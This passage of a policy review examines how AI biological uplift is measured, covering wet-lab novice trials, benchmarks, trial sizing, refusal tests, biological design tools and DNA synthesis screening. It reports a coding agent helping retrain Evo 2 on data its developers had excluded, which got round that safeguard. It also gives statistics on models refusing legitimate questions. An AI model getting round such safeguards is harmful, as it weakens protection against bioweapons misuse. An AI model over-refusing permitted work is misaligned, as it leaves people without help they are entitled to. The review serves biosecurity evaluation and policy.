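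One reason for the rest of the gap between the benchmark and trial results is that a written question already contains the details that matter, and most of the benchmarks also list the possible answers. Participants in the trial had to describe their problems themselves. Those with models could upload photographs, but 40% never did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells shows things that a written description leaves out.

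The scoring also differed. A wrong answer on a benchmark affects only the score for that question. In the trial, one wrong choice of material could spoil days of work, and success on the main measure required three finished products. A model that is right about half the time would give an untrained person an impressive score on a difficult exam, but that level of reliability is poor for a long procedure.

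For DNA assembly, participants needed models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific fragments, but Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these wrong. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". More people with models than without produced the virus, but fewer assembled the DNA. That one task may be a large part of why people with models did no better on the core sequence.

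Novices in both studies lacked some of the skill needed to get good answers from a model. This shows in the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them on computer tasks, but it is harder to measure in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used models more were more likely to succeed at cell culture, which suggests that more prompting alone would not have helped. But people may have asked more questions because they were struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

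Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, accepts in a commentary for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what models can do in practice. Users may need longer to learn how to work with the models, and other developers may take months to build tools that make the models more useful. Righetti still thinks the trial shows that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Both points can be true, though there is better evidence for the lower risk than for the underestimate.

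The longer study period probably also reduced the benefit of having a model. A novice cannot learn virology in 90 minutes with a search engine, so a model that explains the question helps a lot. Over eight weeks, people without models could watch videos, make mistakes and try again. The cell culture results fit this explanation, since models helped the typical participant succeed about two weeks sooner but had a much smaller effect on the final success rate.

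The trial only partly supports the view, held by many observers, that a lack of tacit knowledge explains the laboratory result. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had thought would depend on in-person teaching. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on inexperience as protection. The cell culture result supports that argument. However, 93% of the same group did not complete all three core tasks, so needing several basic skills in a row can still be a serious obstacle.

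### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable wet-lab trial with 2026 models by early December. Hong and colleagues' participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

The nearest substitute is the SecureBio and RAND review of the trial's chat records, published in November 2026. In one example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. The group with models fell behind in DNA assembly, so if wrong advice was the main obstacle there, a repeat of the trial could give a noticeably different result. But the review measured only the quality of advice, and the computer study shows that novices can fail to use much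 of a model's ability.

Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected only a small change. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those predictions before the review appeared, and they had also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise.

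## The case for long interactive tests alongside benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their computer study that evaluators need "sustained, interactive uplift evaluations alongside traditional benchmarks". The argument is that someone misusing AI for biology would probably work with models for weeks or months, asking follow-up questions and making mistakes, but benchmarks test models without such a user. Benchmarks alone can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, so anyone deciding how to release a model needs both kinds of test.

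The assumption that people will use a model over a long period is well supported for laboratory work. In the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Between week 2 and week 8, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. A one-day test would have missed these changes. The assumption is weaker for someone who already has most of the skills and needs only one answer. It will also weaken as AI agents do more of the work. Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, already wrote a virus protocol about as well as trained biologists who were using the model.

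Benchmarks leave out the user, and they are also tidier than real work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many of the questions in technical vocabulary, yet evaluators often treat the scores as predictions about novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, notes that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

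There is good evidence that tests without a user can overstate the danger. Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, and novices in the laboratory gained less from models than experts had expected from the benchmarks. The evidence that such tests can also understate the danger is weaker. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and had them choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user who could supply such a hint would get more from a model than its score suggests. However, whoever wrote the hints presumably knew the answer, which a novice would not.

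A low score on a thorough benchmark can be enough to clear a model without a human trial. The leading models now outscore experts, so decisions about them need both kinds of test. In the METR commentary, Luca Righetti, a senior author on the wet-lab trial, proposes that researchers run such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would still run on every model.

So far, researchers can check benchmark scores against only one large laboratory trial. It shows roughly what the scores of mid-2025 meant for novices, but not how quickly human success rises as scores rise. Even with trials twice a year, a rough estimate of that rate would take a couple of years.

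### How many people a trial needs

One objection is that human trials are too small to settle anything. Suppose a government wants to know whether models double novices' success, from the 6.6% that the internet-only group achieved to 13.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

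n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the numbers in the first bracket correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 6.18 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356, or about 250 people per group. The trial had 76 in one group and 77 in the other. (The earlier figure of 320 was for a two-sided test, which also looks for harm.)

| Success rate with models | Compared with 6.6% | People needed per group |
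|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | Double | 250 |
| 19.8% | Triple | 78 |
| 21.6% | 15 percentage points higher | 64 |
| 33.0% | Five times | 25 |

A trial of the existing size could therefore detect a gain of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a result with clearer policy implications, but it would probably miss a doubling. Detecting a doubling in a two-sided test would take about 540 people per group under the stricter 0.005 threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

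Easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed. If 20% of the control group succeeded, about 62 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate close to 20%, and they might have learned from a larger pilot that their tasks were too hard. But easier tasks would be less like the work that worries governments.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. At about $12,400 per participant, a 500-person trial would cost about $6.2 million, and probably less because many costs are fixed. Companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat, but Righetti argues that they lose much of their value once models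 beat experts, which often happens within months.

Righetti thinks people who can organise such a trial are the scarcer resource. This one needed four people's full attention for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. A permanent team could reuse much of that work. A government that pays for one trial at a time would keep losing the staff who know how to run them.

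### What fits into a 30-day review

The voluntary federal review in the United States lasts 30 days, which is too short for an eight-week trial. The trial's laboratory sessions total only 156 hours, or about 20 full working days, but they can't be packed into 30 days because cells need time to grow and participants need time to fail and start again. Even in cell culture, the core task with the highest success rate, fewer than half of the participants with models had succeeded by day 30.

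Automated benchmarks, agentic evaluations and refusal tests fit into a model's release schedule because testers can run them in hours or days. Short written trials can fit too if someone has already recruited the participants and graders. Anthropic's virus-protocol trials took three or four days. Laboratory trials have to run on a separate schedule, with researchers adding new models as developers release them. Righetti suggests that if governments ever need constant evidence, researchers could recruit new participants continuously.

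Developers also need time to act on a bad result. Righetti estimates that the filters companies now use against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that started this work only after a trial showed danger would have to delay its release or go ahead without filters. Righetti therefore advises companies to build and test safeguards early, and to decide in advance which trial results would require them.

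### Old models and open weights

A slow trial also measures old models. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study, which makes the cause of any difference clearer but worsens this problem, because developers may have replaced the model by the time participants finish.

Old results are still useful if researchers connect them to tests of newer models. The review by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests a way to do this with few resources. The chat records of the 2025 trial contain questions from confused beginners, which researchers can put to each new model. This test is more realistic than an exam written by experts, but it cannot show how the conversation would have continued or whether the beginner would have followed better advice.

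Another weakness is that participants in the 2025 trial could switch freely between the models of three companies. That is realistic, but a regulator can't tell from the result whose model needs stronger safeguards. Medical researchers sometimes compare several drugs with one shared control group, and researchers could test AI models the same way. Testing three models would then take about 1,000 people, at 250 per group, instead of 1,500 in three separate trials.

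Righetti accepts that testing after release makes sense only if the developer can still change course. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but a company that has released an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download, modify and keep the model.

The 2025 trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper reporting it is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at around four months. If that lead held then, people could probably download models as capable as the ones tested before the results were public. For trials of closed models to guide decisions about open ones, researchers would have to finish and report them within those four months. An eight-week trial leaves about two months for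 everything else, so governments would probably need to see early results in confidence.

### Novices or trained biologists

Almost all the laboratory evidence concerns novices, and critics argue that trained people matter more. The argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass death with a pathogen if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 would-be attackers, while the expected number among 200,000 people with biology doctorates would be 0.2. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to contribute equally to the risk.

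An equally large difference in ability may offset that ratio. If one novice in 100,000 and one trained biologist in 50 could succeed, slightly more biologists than novices would be capable. The assumption that both groups are equally willing to attack is also doubtful. People with graduate training led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and US investigators concluded that an Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Despite its leaders' training, however, the cult's biological programme failed in its attempts to spread disease.

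Trained people may also benefit from a model earlier than novices do. They know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, which the novices in both 2026 studies often could not do. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that specialists in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. If that is right, expert uplift is the earlier warning, and a government that waits for a novice to succeed may have missed a period in which models were already helping more capable people. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, which fits this pattern, although the biologists also had a less restricted model.

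The early-warning argument is the stronger of the two for deciding what to study next. Researchers have already run a large laboratory trial with novices, but nobody appears to have published one with trained biologists or with people in between, such as biology graduates who have never worked with viruses. Novice trials should still continue, because a model that helps novices could add far more people to the group that worries governments.

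Righetti agrees that studies of experts need to start soon but expects them to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and a postdoctoral researcher with three years' experience is not comparable to a professor with twenty. Success is also hard to define for research nobody has done before, and work closer to real dual-use problems needs stricter supervision.

A crossover design would reduce the effect of differences between experts. Each person does one task with a model and a similar task without it, and half the group starts with the model. Researchers then compare each person's two results. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover needs only about a fifth as many participants as a trial with separate groups. The main drawback is that people may carry what they learned in the first task into the second.

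### Hazardous information

Human trials can create hazardous information, including attack plans and chat logs in which an unprotected model explains a dangerous step. Harmless substitutes remove much of this risk. The wet-lab trial used them throughout, and its participants learned techniques that universities teach to undergraduates. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board.

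Written planning exercises are harder to justify because they produce attack plans that someone has to store securely, and they measure practical skill less well. A harmless laboratory task is the better choice where it can be used to test the same thing.

### Cheaper tests that fill part of the gap

Agentic evaluations show what a model can do without a skilled user. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three software tasks related to making DNA. One was designing fragments that join into a longer sequence, another was programming a laboratory robot, and the third concerned weaknesses in synthesis screening. Between 9 and 13 experts also attempted each task, with up to five hours each and 175 hours in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 for fragment design and 0.20 for the robot task, while the lowest model scores were 0.70 and 0.51.

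Liu and colleagues also ran the task on a physical robot. A person passed a model's code to the robot and any error messages back to the model, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. In the wet-lab trial, only 12 of the 77 novices with access to models managed DNA assembly. The tasks were quite different, because the novices had to choose their own fragments and materials, but the contrast suggests that automation could remove some of the manual difficulty that held novices back.

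ABC-Bench probably exaggerates the gap between models and experts because every task required programming. Biologists would normally design fragments with dedicated software, and several lost points through coding errors. Three of the eight models refused the screening task on every attempt, so the test did not measure their ability at that task.

Scoring partial progress gets more information from a human trial without adding participants. In the wet-lab trial, it revealed signs that AI helped participants, which the main result did not show. Researchers should define the steps they will score before the trial, so that they don't choose ones that favour a particular answer.

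Partial progress is a useful warning, but it may not lead to success, as the DNA assembly results showed. If the final step is the hardest, a model can help many people get closer without increasing the number who finish.

Statistical rules fixed in advance can make a human trial easier to act on. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, describes a study in which 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans in four weapons domains. Some used an unreleased model. Others used only the internet, and about half of those returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. Specialists who did not know which plans involved the model graded each plan at least four times.

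To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers found material uplift for radiological weapons but none for biological ones. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Governments could copy this sequence of threshold, test, fix and retest.

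The biology result offers only limited reassurance. The comparison of new plans involved 49 people with the model and 90 without. A comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary) or more, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise that minimum. The study also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so the second-day results cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of more time. Because nobody carried out the plans, the graders could only estimate whether they would work. A more cautious rule would require the developer to show that any uplift is smaller than the threshold.

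Another approach is to test a model with its safeguards on. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, offers a way to work out which safeguard caused a result. Many services add their own filter to a model that already refuses some requests. If the model refuses a share P of legitimate questions and the filter blocks a share D of the rest, the total share that goes unanswered is P + (1 − P) × D. If P is 33% and D is 10%, the total is about 40%.

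Adding a filter cannot lower the share of legitimate questions blocked below the share the model already refuses on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of the legitimate questions in one of Mahato's tests, so no added filter could have met a limit of 20%. In another test, two of six combinations of model and filter met that limit while still blocking more dual-use requests than harmless ones. In both, that difference came entirely from the model's own refusals, since one filter added nothing and the other made the distinction slightly worse.

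Despite the title, no human users took part, and Mahato does not claim to have measured human ability or biological risk. A human trial could do so by comparing three groups: one using only the internet, one also using an unprotected model, and one also using a protected model. If, for example, 7% of the first group succeeded, 20% of the second and 9% of the third, the safeguards would have removed 11 of the 13 percentage points of uplift.

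Refusal tests are much faster than long interactive tests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 requests written by specialists. For ordinary users, a model should refuse 398 of the requests and answer the other 144, which are harmless but often close to a dangerous subject. Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the requests they should refuse, and no open-weight model exceeded 47.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of correct refusals but answered only 76.3% of the harmless requests, while most models answered more than 98%.

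The same models also changed within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four of them in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed about the same. A test before release is therefore a poor guide to a model's safeguards a few months later.

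Developers have begun to publish BioTIER results themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6%, the second highest among the 13 models compared. Eight Claude models in the larger comparison scored above 90%, so a model's rank depends heavily on which other models the developer includes.

BioTIER uses single requests in English and makes no attempt to get around safeguards. It counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of uplift. This bound covers only direct requests, since a persistent user might get answers that a single request would not produce.

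### A testing schedule

The schedule below combines findings and recommendations from the sources, none of which sets out a complete schedule. A government could adopt it with or without a formal licensing system.

| When | What to do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before any model arrives | Set the smallest effect that would cause concern and the response to it. Keep participants, graders and ethics approval ready. | Prevent arguments about thresholds after the results are known |
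| Days 1–10 of a 30-day review | Run difficult benchmarks and agentic tasks with safeguards off, and refusal tests with safeguards on. | Find out whether the model is clearly more capable than those already studied |
| Days 11–25, if it is | Run a written trial of two or three days with novices and trained biologists. | Look for a large jump in what people can do |
| Days 26–30 | Decide on safeguards and the form of release. | Act before the public has access |
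| Monthly after release | Repeat the refusal tests. | Detect weakened or excessive safeguards |
| Every six months | Start a laboratory trial of several current models with a shared control group, scoring partial progress. Report early results to the government within two months of the end. | Measure practical uplift and check the benchmarks |
| After each trial | Put the novices' questions to newer models and revise the thresholds. | Keep the results useful for longer |

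Laboratory trials would need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling from the 2025 baseline. A government that can afford only 80 per group should say publicly that its trial is designed to detect a tripling. Trials with trained biologists would begin as small pilots, since nobody yet knows how many would finish a task without a model.

The schedule depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards after release. For an open-weight model, the government would need evidence before anyone can download it. It could ask the developer to hold back the weights until a laboratory trial has tested a closed model with similar or higher benchmark scores. That might delay some open models by several months and hinder the researchers who rely on them, so the government should make this request only for models that exceed the capability threshold in the first ten days of testing.

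## Specialised biological models and DNA synthesis screening

Almost all the tests described so far involve language models, and specialised biological models need their own. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, that safety rules written for language models, with their content filters and refusals, also fit these tools badly.

The developers are different too. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Most are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. About 58% come with the code needed to run them and 23% with downloadable weights. Just 3.8% are available only through an online interface that the developer controls.

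### What the 3% figure measures

Bengio and colleagues report Epoch AI's finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They cite it alongside a risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, but the index is a separate project that measured different things.

In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov described Epoch AI's data on more than 360 biology models. They favoured recent models that stood out for capability, size or scientific impact. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and fewer than 3% of the models had any. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

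The 2026 survey found almost the same share, 3.2%, but its database included frontier language models, which accounted for more than half of the models with safeguards. Without those language models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the data from published papers. Its staff then checked every model recorded as having safeguards but did not check most of those recorded as having none, so the true share could be somewhat higher. The survey did not assess whether the safeguards worked.

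A missing safeguard matters only if the tool could do serious harm, and many could not. The RAND index tried to identify those that could. It found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties. It gave 57 of the most advanced a combined score based on their capabilities relevant to misuse, their maturity and how easily people could get them.

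RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues add that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

The count of eight tools is more useful for policy than the 97% figure, because it suggests that the immediate problem is small enough for a government to examine tool by tool, although people may already have copied those eight. The index helps to choose tools for closer testing, and a Red rating does not show that anyone could cause harm with the tool. The index will also go out of date, since most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings current and will share the detailed assessments only with governments.

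### Language-model agents as operators

Until recently, biological models were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse. Language-model agents can now often choose the right tool, prepare its input, run it and judge the output.

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues at SecureBio gave AI agents a protein-design project involving a virus that infects humans. They withheld the virus's name and other hazardous details from publication. One task was to plan the project, and eight more covered the steps of carrying it out. The agents received the correct results of earlier steps where they needed them, and each agent attempted each task ten times. Eleven experts in protein design or related fields did three of the tasks without AI assistants, with one to four hours for each.

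| Task (scored from 0 to 1) | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Producing designs with a biological model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The agents were good at finding data and choosing suitable software, and the best two did this perfectly in every run. They were much worse at steps that required biological judgement. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying an agent's success rates on the eight steps to estimate its chance of completing the whole project. Gemini 3 Pro always succeeded on four steps and had success rates of 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% on the others, which gives about 2.7%. An agent can easily try again, but someone still has to recognise which attempt worked.

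Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two best performers. Anthropic had released it in 2025 without the stricter safeguards it put on Claude Opus 4, which was among the seven that refused. The comparison suggests that the safeguards made a practical difference, and that leaving them off the smaller model allowed it to carry out tasks that Opus 4 refused.

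Cai and colleagues conclude that language models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design. ABLE supports this only indirectly, because no novices took part and nobody made the proteins. Software graded the designs by predicting how they would behave. However, the models it tested are now old. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's June 2026 model, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, excelled at running protein-design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools.

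The ability to write software matters because it lets an agent do more than operate existing tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research institute GovAI, distinguishes between using biological models, modifying them and building new ones. Building one can take only a few people. Three MIT graduate students made Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months.

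They also modified a model themselves. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genome sequences, had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data as a precaution. In March 2026 Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to retrain the model on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The work took a weekend and cost less than $1,000, and the agent never refused.

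Retraining changed the model only modestly. The team measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next letter of a sequence. Random guessing among DNA's four letters gives a score of 4. The median fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for retraining, but only from 3.60 to 3.09 on viruses held back for testing, and the second difference was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the altered model poses little risk, because other public models already do better on the relevant tasks. The experiment also had no control group, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice. It is better evidence about the safeguard than about the danger. Evo 2 is among the few biological models whose developers took precautions, and someone from outside the field could start to undo them in two days.

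### Proteins from a general-purpose model

In November 2026 OpenAI had a language model do part of the specialised models' work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 used only reasoning and code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. A specialised model then proposed amino-acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

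OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. The average is therefore a poor predictor of success with a new target. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand and how they define binding.

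In other experiments, the model supplied the sequences itself. For three new protein shapes, 14 of 107 designs bound. When OpenAI had the model redesign the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound. The higher rate is unsurprising because it started from antibodies that already worked.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, some scientists suspect that such results partly reproduce the models' training data. OpenAI found that two very different sequences for the same new shape both showed signs of binding, which is evidence against simple memorisation. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life-sciences research, said that key stages still need specialised systems. Predicting a protein's complete structure remains a clear weakness.

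The targets were medical, and binding to a target is only one of the things a useful or harmful protein must do, so none of this measures misuse. The result matters more for the scope of regulation, because it weakens the distinction between general and specialised models. If a general model can do the work, restricting a specialised tool achieves less. But the company that provides the general model can filter requests and close accounts, and is already covered by the European and state laws. Governments would then have more control over this kind of design work than they do now, at least until open-weight language models can do it too.

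### Computing thresholds, access and data

Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Peppin and colleagues note. It was 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Epoch AI finds that biological models whose developers report training computing used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so the rule would have applied only to the largest. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, which was above the threshold. The European threshold of 10^25 is about ten times the computing used for the largest model in Epoch AI's range.

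A computing threshold was probably the wrong instrument anyway. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* questions whether computing power is a good proxy for what these tools can do, and Epoch AI thinks the quality and supply of data limit them more than computing power does. A small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless proteins.

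In August 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Anita Cicero and their co-authors proposed in *Science* mandatory testing for models trained on biological data with very large amounts of computing, and for smaller models trained on especially sensitive data. No federal law has followed. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed voluntary testing before release, but Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of models and risk-related tests for 2.3%.

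Developers can also control who uses a tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, has published a framework for such managed access that covers levels of risk, tiers of access to match them, and ways to verify that a user is legitimate. A harmless tool could stay open to everyone, while users of a riskier one might have to show an institutional affiliation and a reason for the work. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, to selected researchers. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a growing number of companies that offer design services through a website without releasing their model weights.

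Managed access, unlike open release, lets the developer change the terms later. But it requires running servers and checking applicants, which is a lot to ask of a university group that built a model for one paper. The burden is easier to defend if it falls on few tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) sensibly concentrates on tools that materially help with biological design, engineering or experimental planning, and sets aside many that only classify or interpret data.

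The remaining option is to limit the training data. Developers can leave dangerous sequences out of a model at little cost, but the Evo 2 experiment shows that this is a weak safeguard when the weights are open and the data are public. Limiting access could work much better for data that nobody has published yet. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost $50,000 now. The Protein Data Bank, which supplied the protein structures it relied on, took decades of work and about $12 billion. If harmful capabilities depend on data that are equally hard to produce, a coding agent cannot easily make up for their absence. Bloomfield and co-authors proposed in 2026 that researchers should need accreditation and approval to use the most worrying new datasets. It is unknown how much harmful capabilities depend on new data, and this may vary between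 biological problems.

### Checking the DNA order

To make a modified virus or a new protein toxin from a computer design, someone would normally order the corresponding DNA, and the company that makes it can check the order. In this check, called synthesis screening, software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff verify the customer's identity and, if the software flags the sequence, their reason for ordering it. Screening works the same way whether the customer used Claude, an open biological model or no AI, so it does not depend on anyone having tested the right model or kept its weights secret.

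The customer check matters because most alarms will be false. Suppose ten of a million orders are malicious, and the software catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which about ten would be real. Most of the false alarms would come from scientists with legitimate orders, and the provider could distinguish these from malicious orders only by using information about the customer.

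AI most directly affects the first part. Screening software mainly checks for similarity to known sequences (homology), but design tools can produce proteins that may do the same job with a different sequence. Microsoft researchers and their partners showed in 2025 that existing software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. That is a good result for a quick fix, but the designs were derived from known proteins, and a protein with no close natural relative would be harder to catch. Teran reports proposals for function-based screening, which would try to predict what a sequence does.

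Screening has other gaps that have little to do with AI. A customer may find a supplier that does not screen. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so there is a case for sharing warning signs among suppliers. Screening also does nothing about pathogens that someone already has.

Screening in the United States has been voluntary. A 2024 White House framework asked scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and Teran still described the arrangement as voluntary in spring 2026.

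The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 4 February 2026, would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and check customers' identities. Teran called it the first serious bipartisan bill to do so, but thought it unclear whether it would advance within 18 months. Its screening duties fall on DNA suppliers, not AI developers, so it would cover AI-assisted designs only when someone tries to have them made. Analysts cited by Teran worry that the bill relies on similarity to known sequences and could miss new designs. Congress could address this by requiring suppliers to pass regular tests with AI-generated sequences, while letting them choose their software.

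Federal rules on high-risk research have traditionally applied to experiments, through the institutions that host them and the grants that fund them. A funded laboratory that wanted to build an AI-designed virus could need approval, while a group that only released the design software might not. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee purely computational work but did not require it. The May 2025 order called for a replacement, and the government issued a new policy on high-risk research in July 2026. Its effect on AI depends largely on whether it requires review of computational work. Even if it does, a policy tied to federal grants would not cover a company that funds its own models.

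### The argument for leaving the tools open

The benefits of biological models are easier to demonstrate than the dangers. According to Teran, researchers reported in early 2026 that proteins they had designed with RFdiffusion bound their targets about as strongly as therapeutic antibodies do. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database builds on an earlier one, which would be much harder if developers kept their weights private. Restrictions could also make defence harder, since function-based screening would probably need biological models.

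Restricting access to the tools would not necessarily make them easier to govern. Teran notes that drug companies already keep some of the most advanced models and datasets to themselves, which may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

Peppin and colleagues found the evidence of risk weak for both biological tools and language models. No human uplift study has compared people using biological tools with people working without them. In recent evaluations, large biological models still struggled to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail in the laboratory, but they also describe a model that designed a heavily modified virus from scratch. The virus worked, though it infects only bacteria.

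These arguments are strong enough to rule out broad licensing of biological models. They are weaker against narrow measures, because a dangerous open model cannot be recalled and only a few tools raise the most concern. Testing the 13 Red tools and their successors would affect little ordinary research. Mandatory screening is even easier to justify, since it would be worth having even if AI added nothing to the risk. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do and how quickly that is changing. Without those measurements, governments have little basis for deciding which new tools to hold back.

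## United States, 2025 and 2026: voluntary federal testing before release

CAISI, the federal centre best placed to take such measurements, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Federal testing has grown a good deal since 2025, and companies now hand over unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed. But President Trump ended the only federal rule that required developers to report test results, and the executive order he signed in June 2026 selects models for review based only on their cyber ability.

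### The end of mandatory reporting

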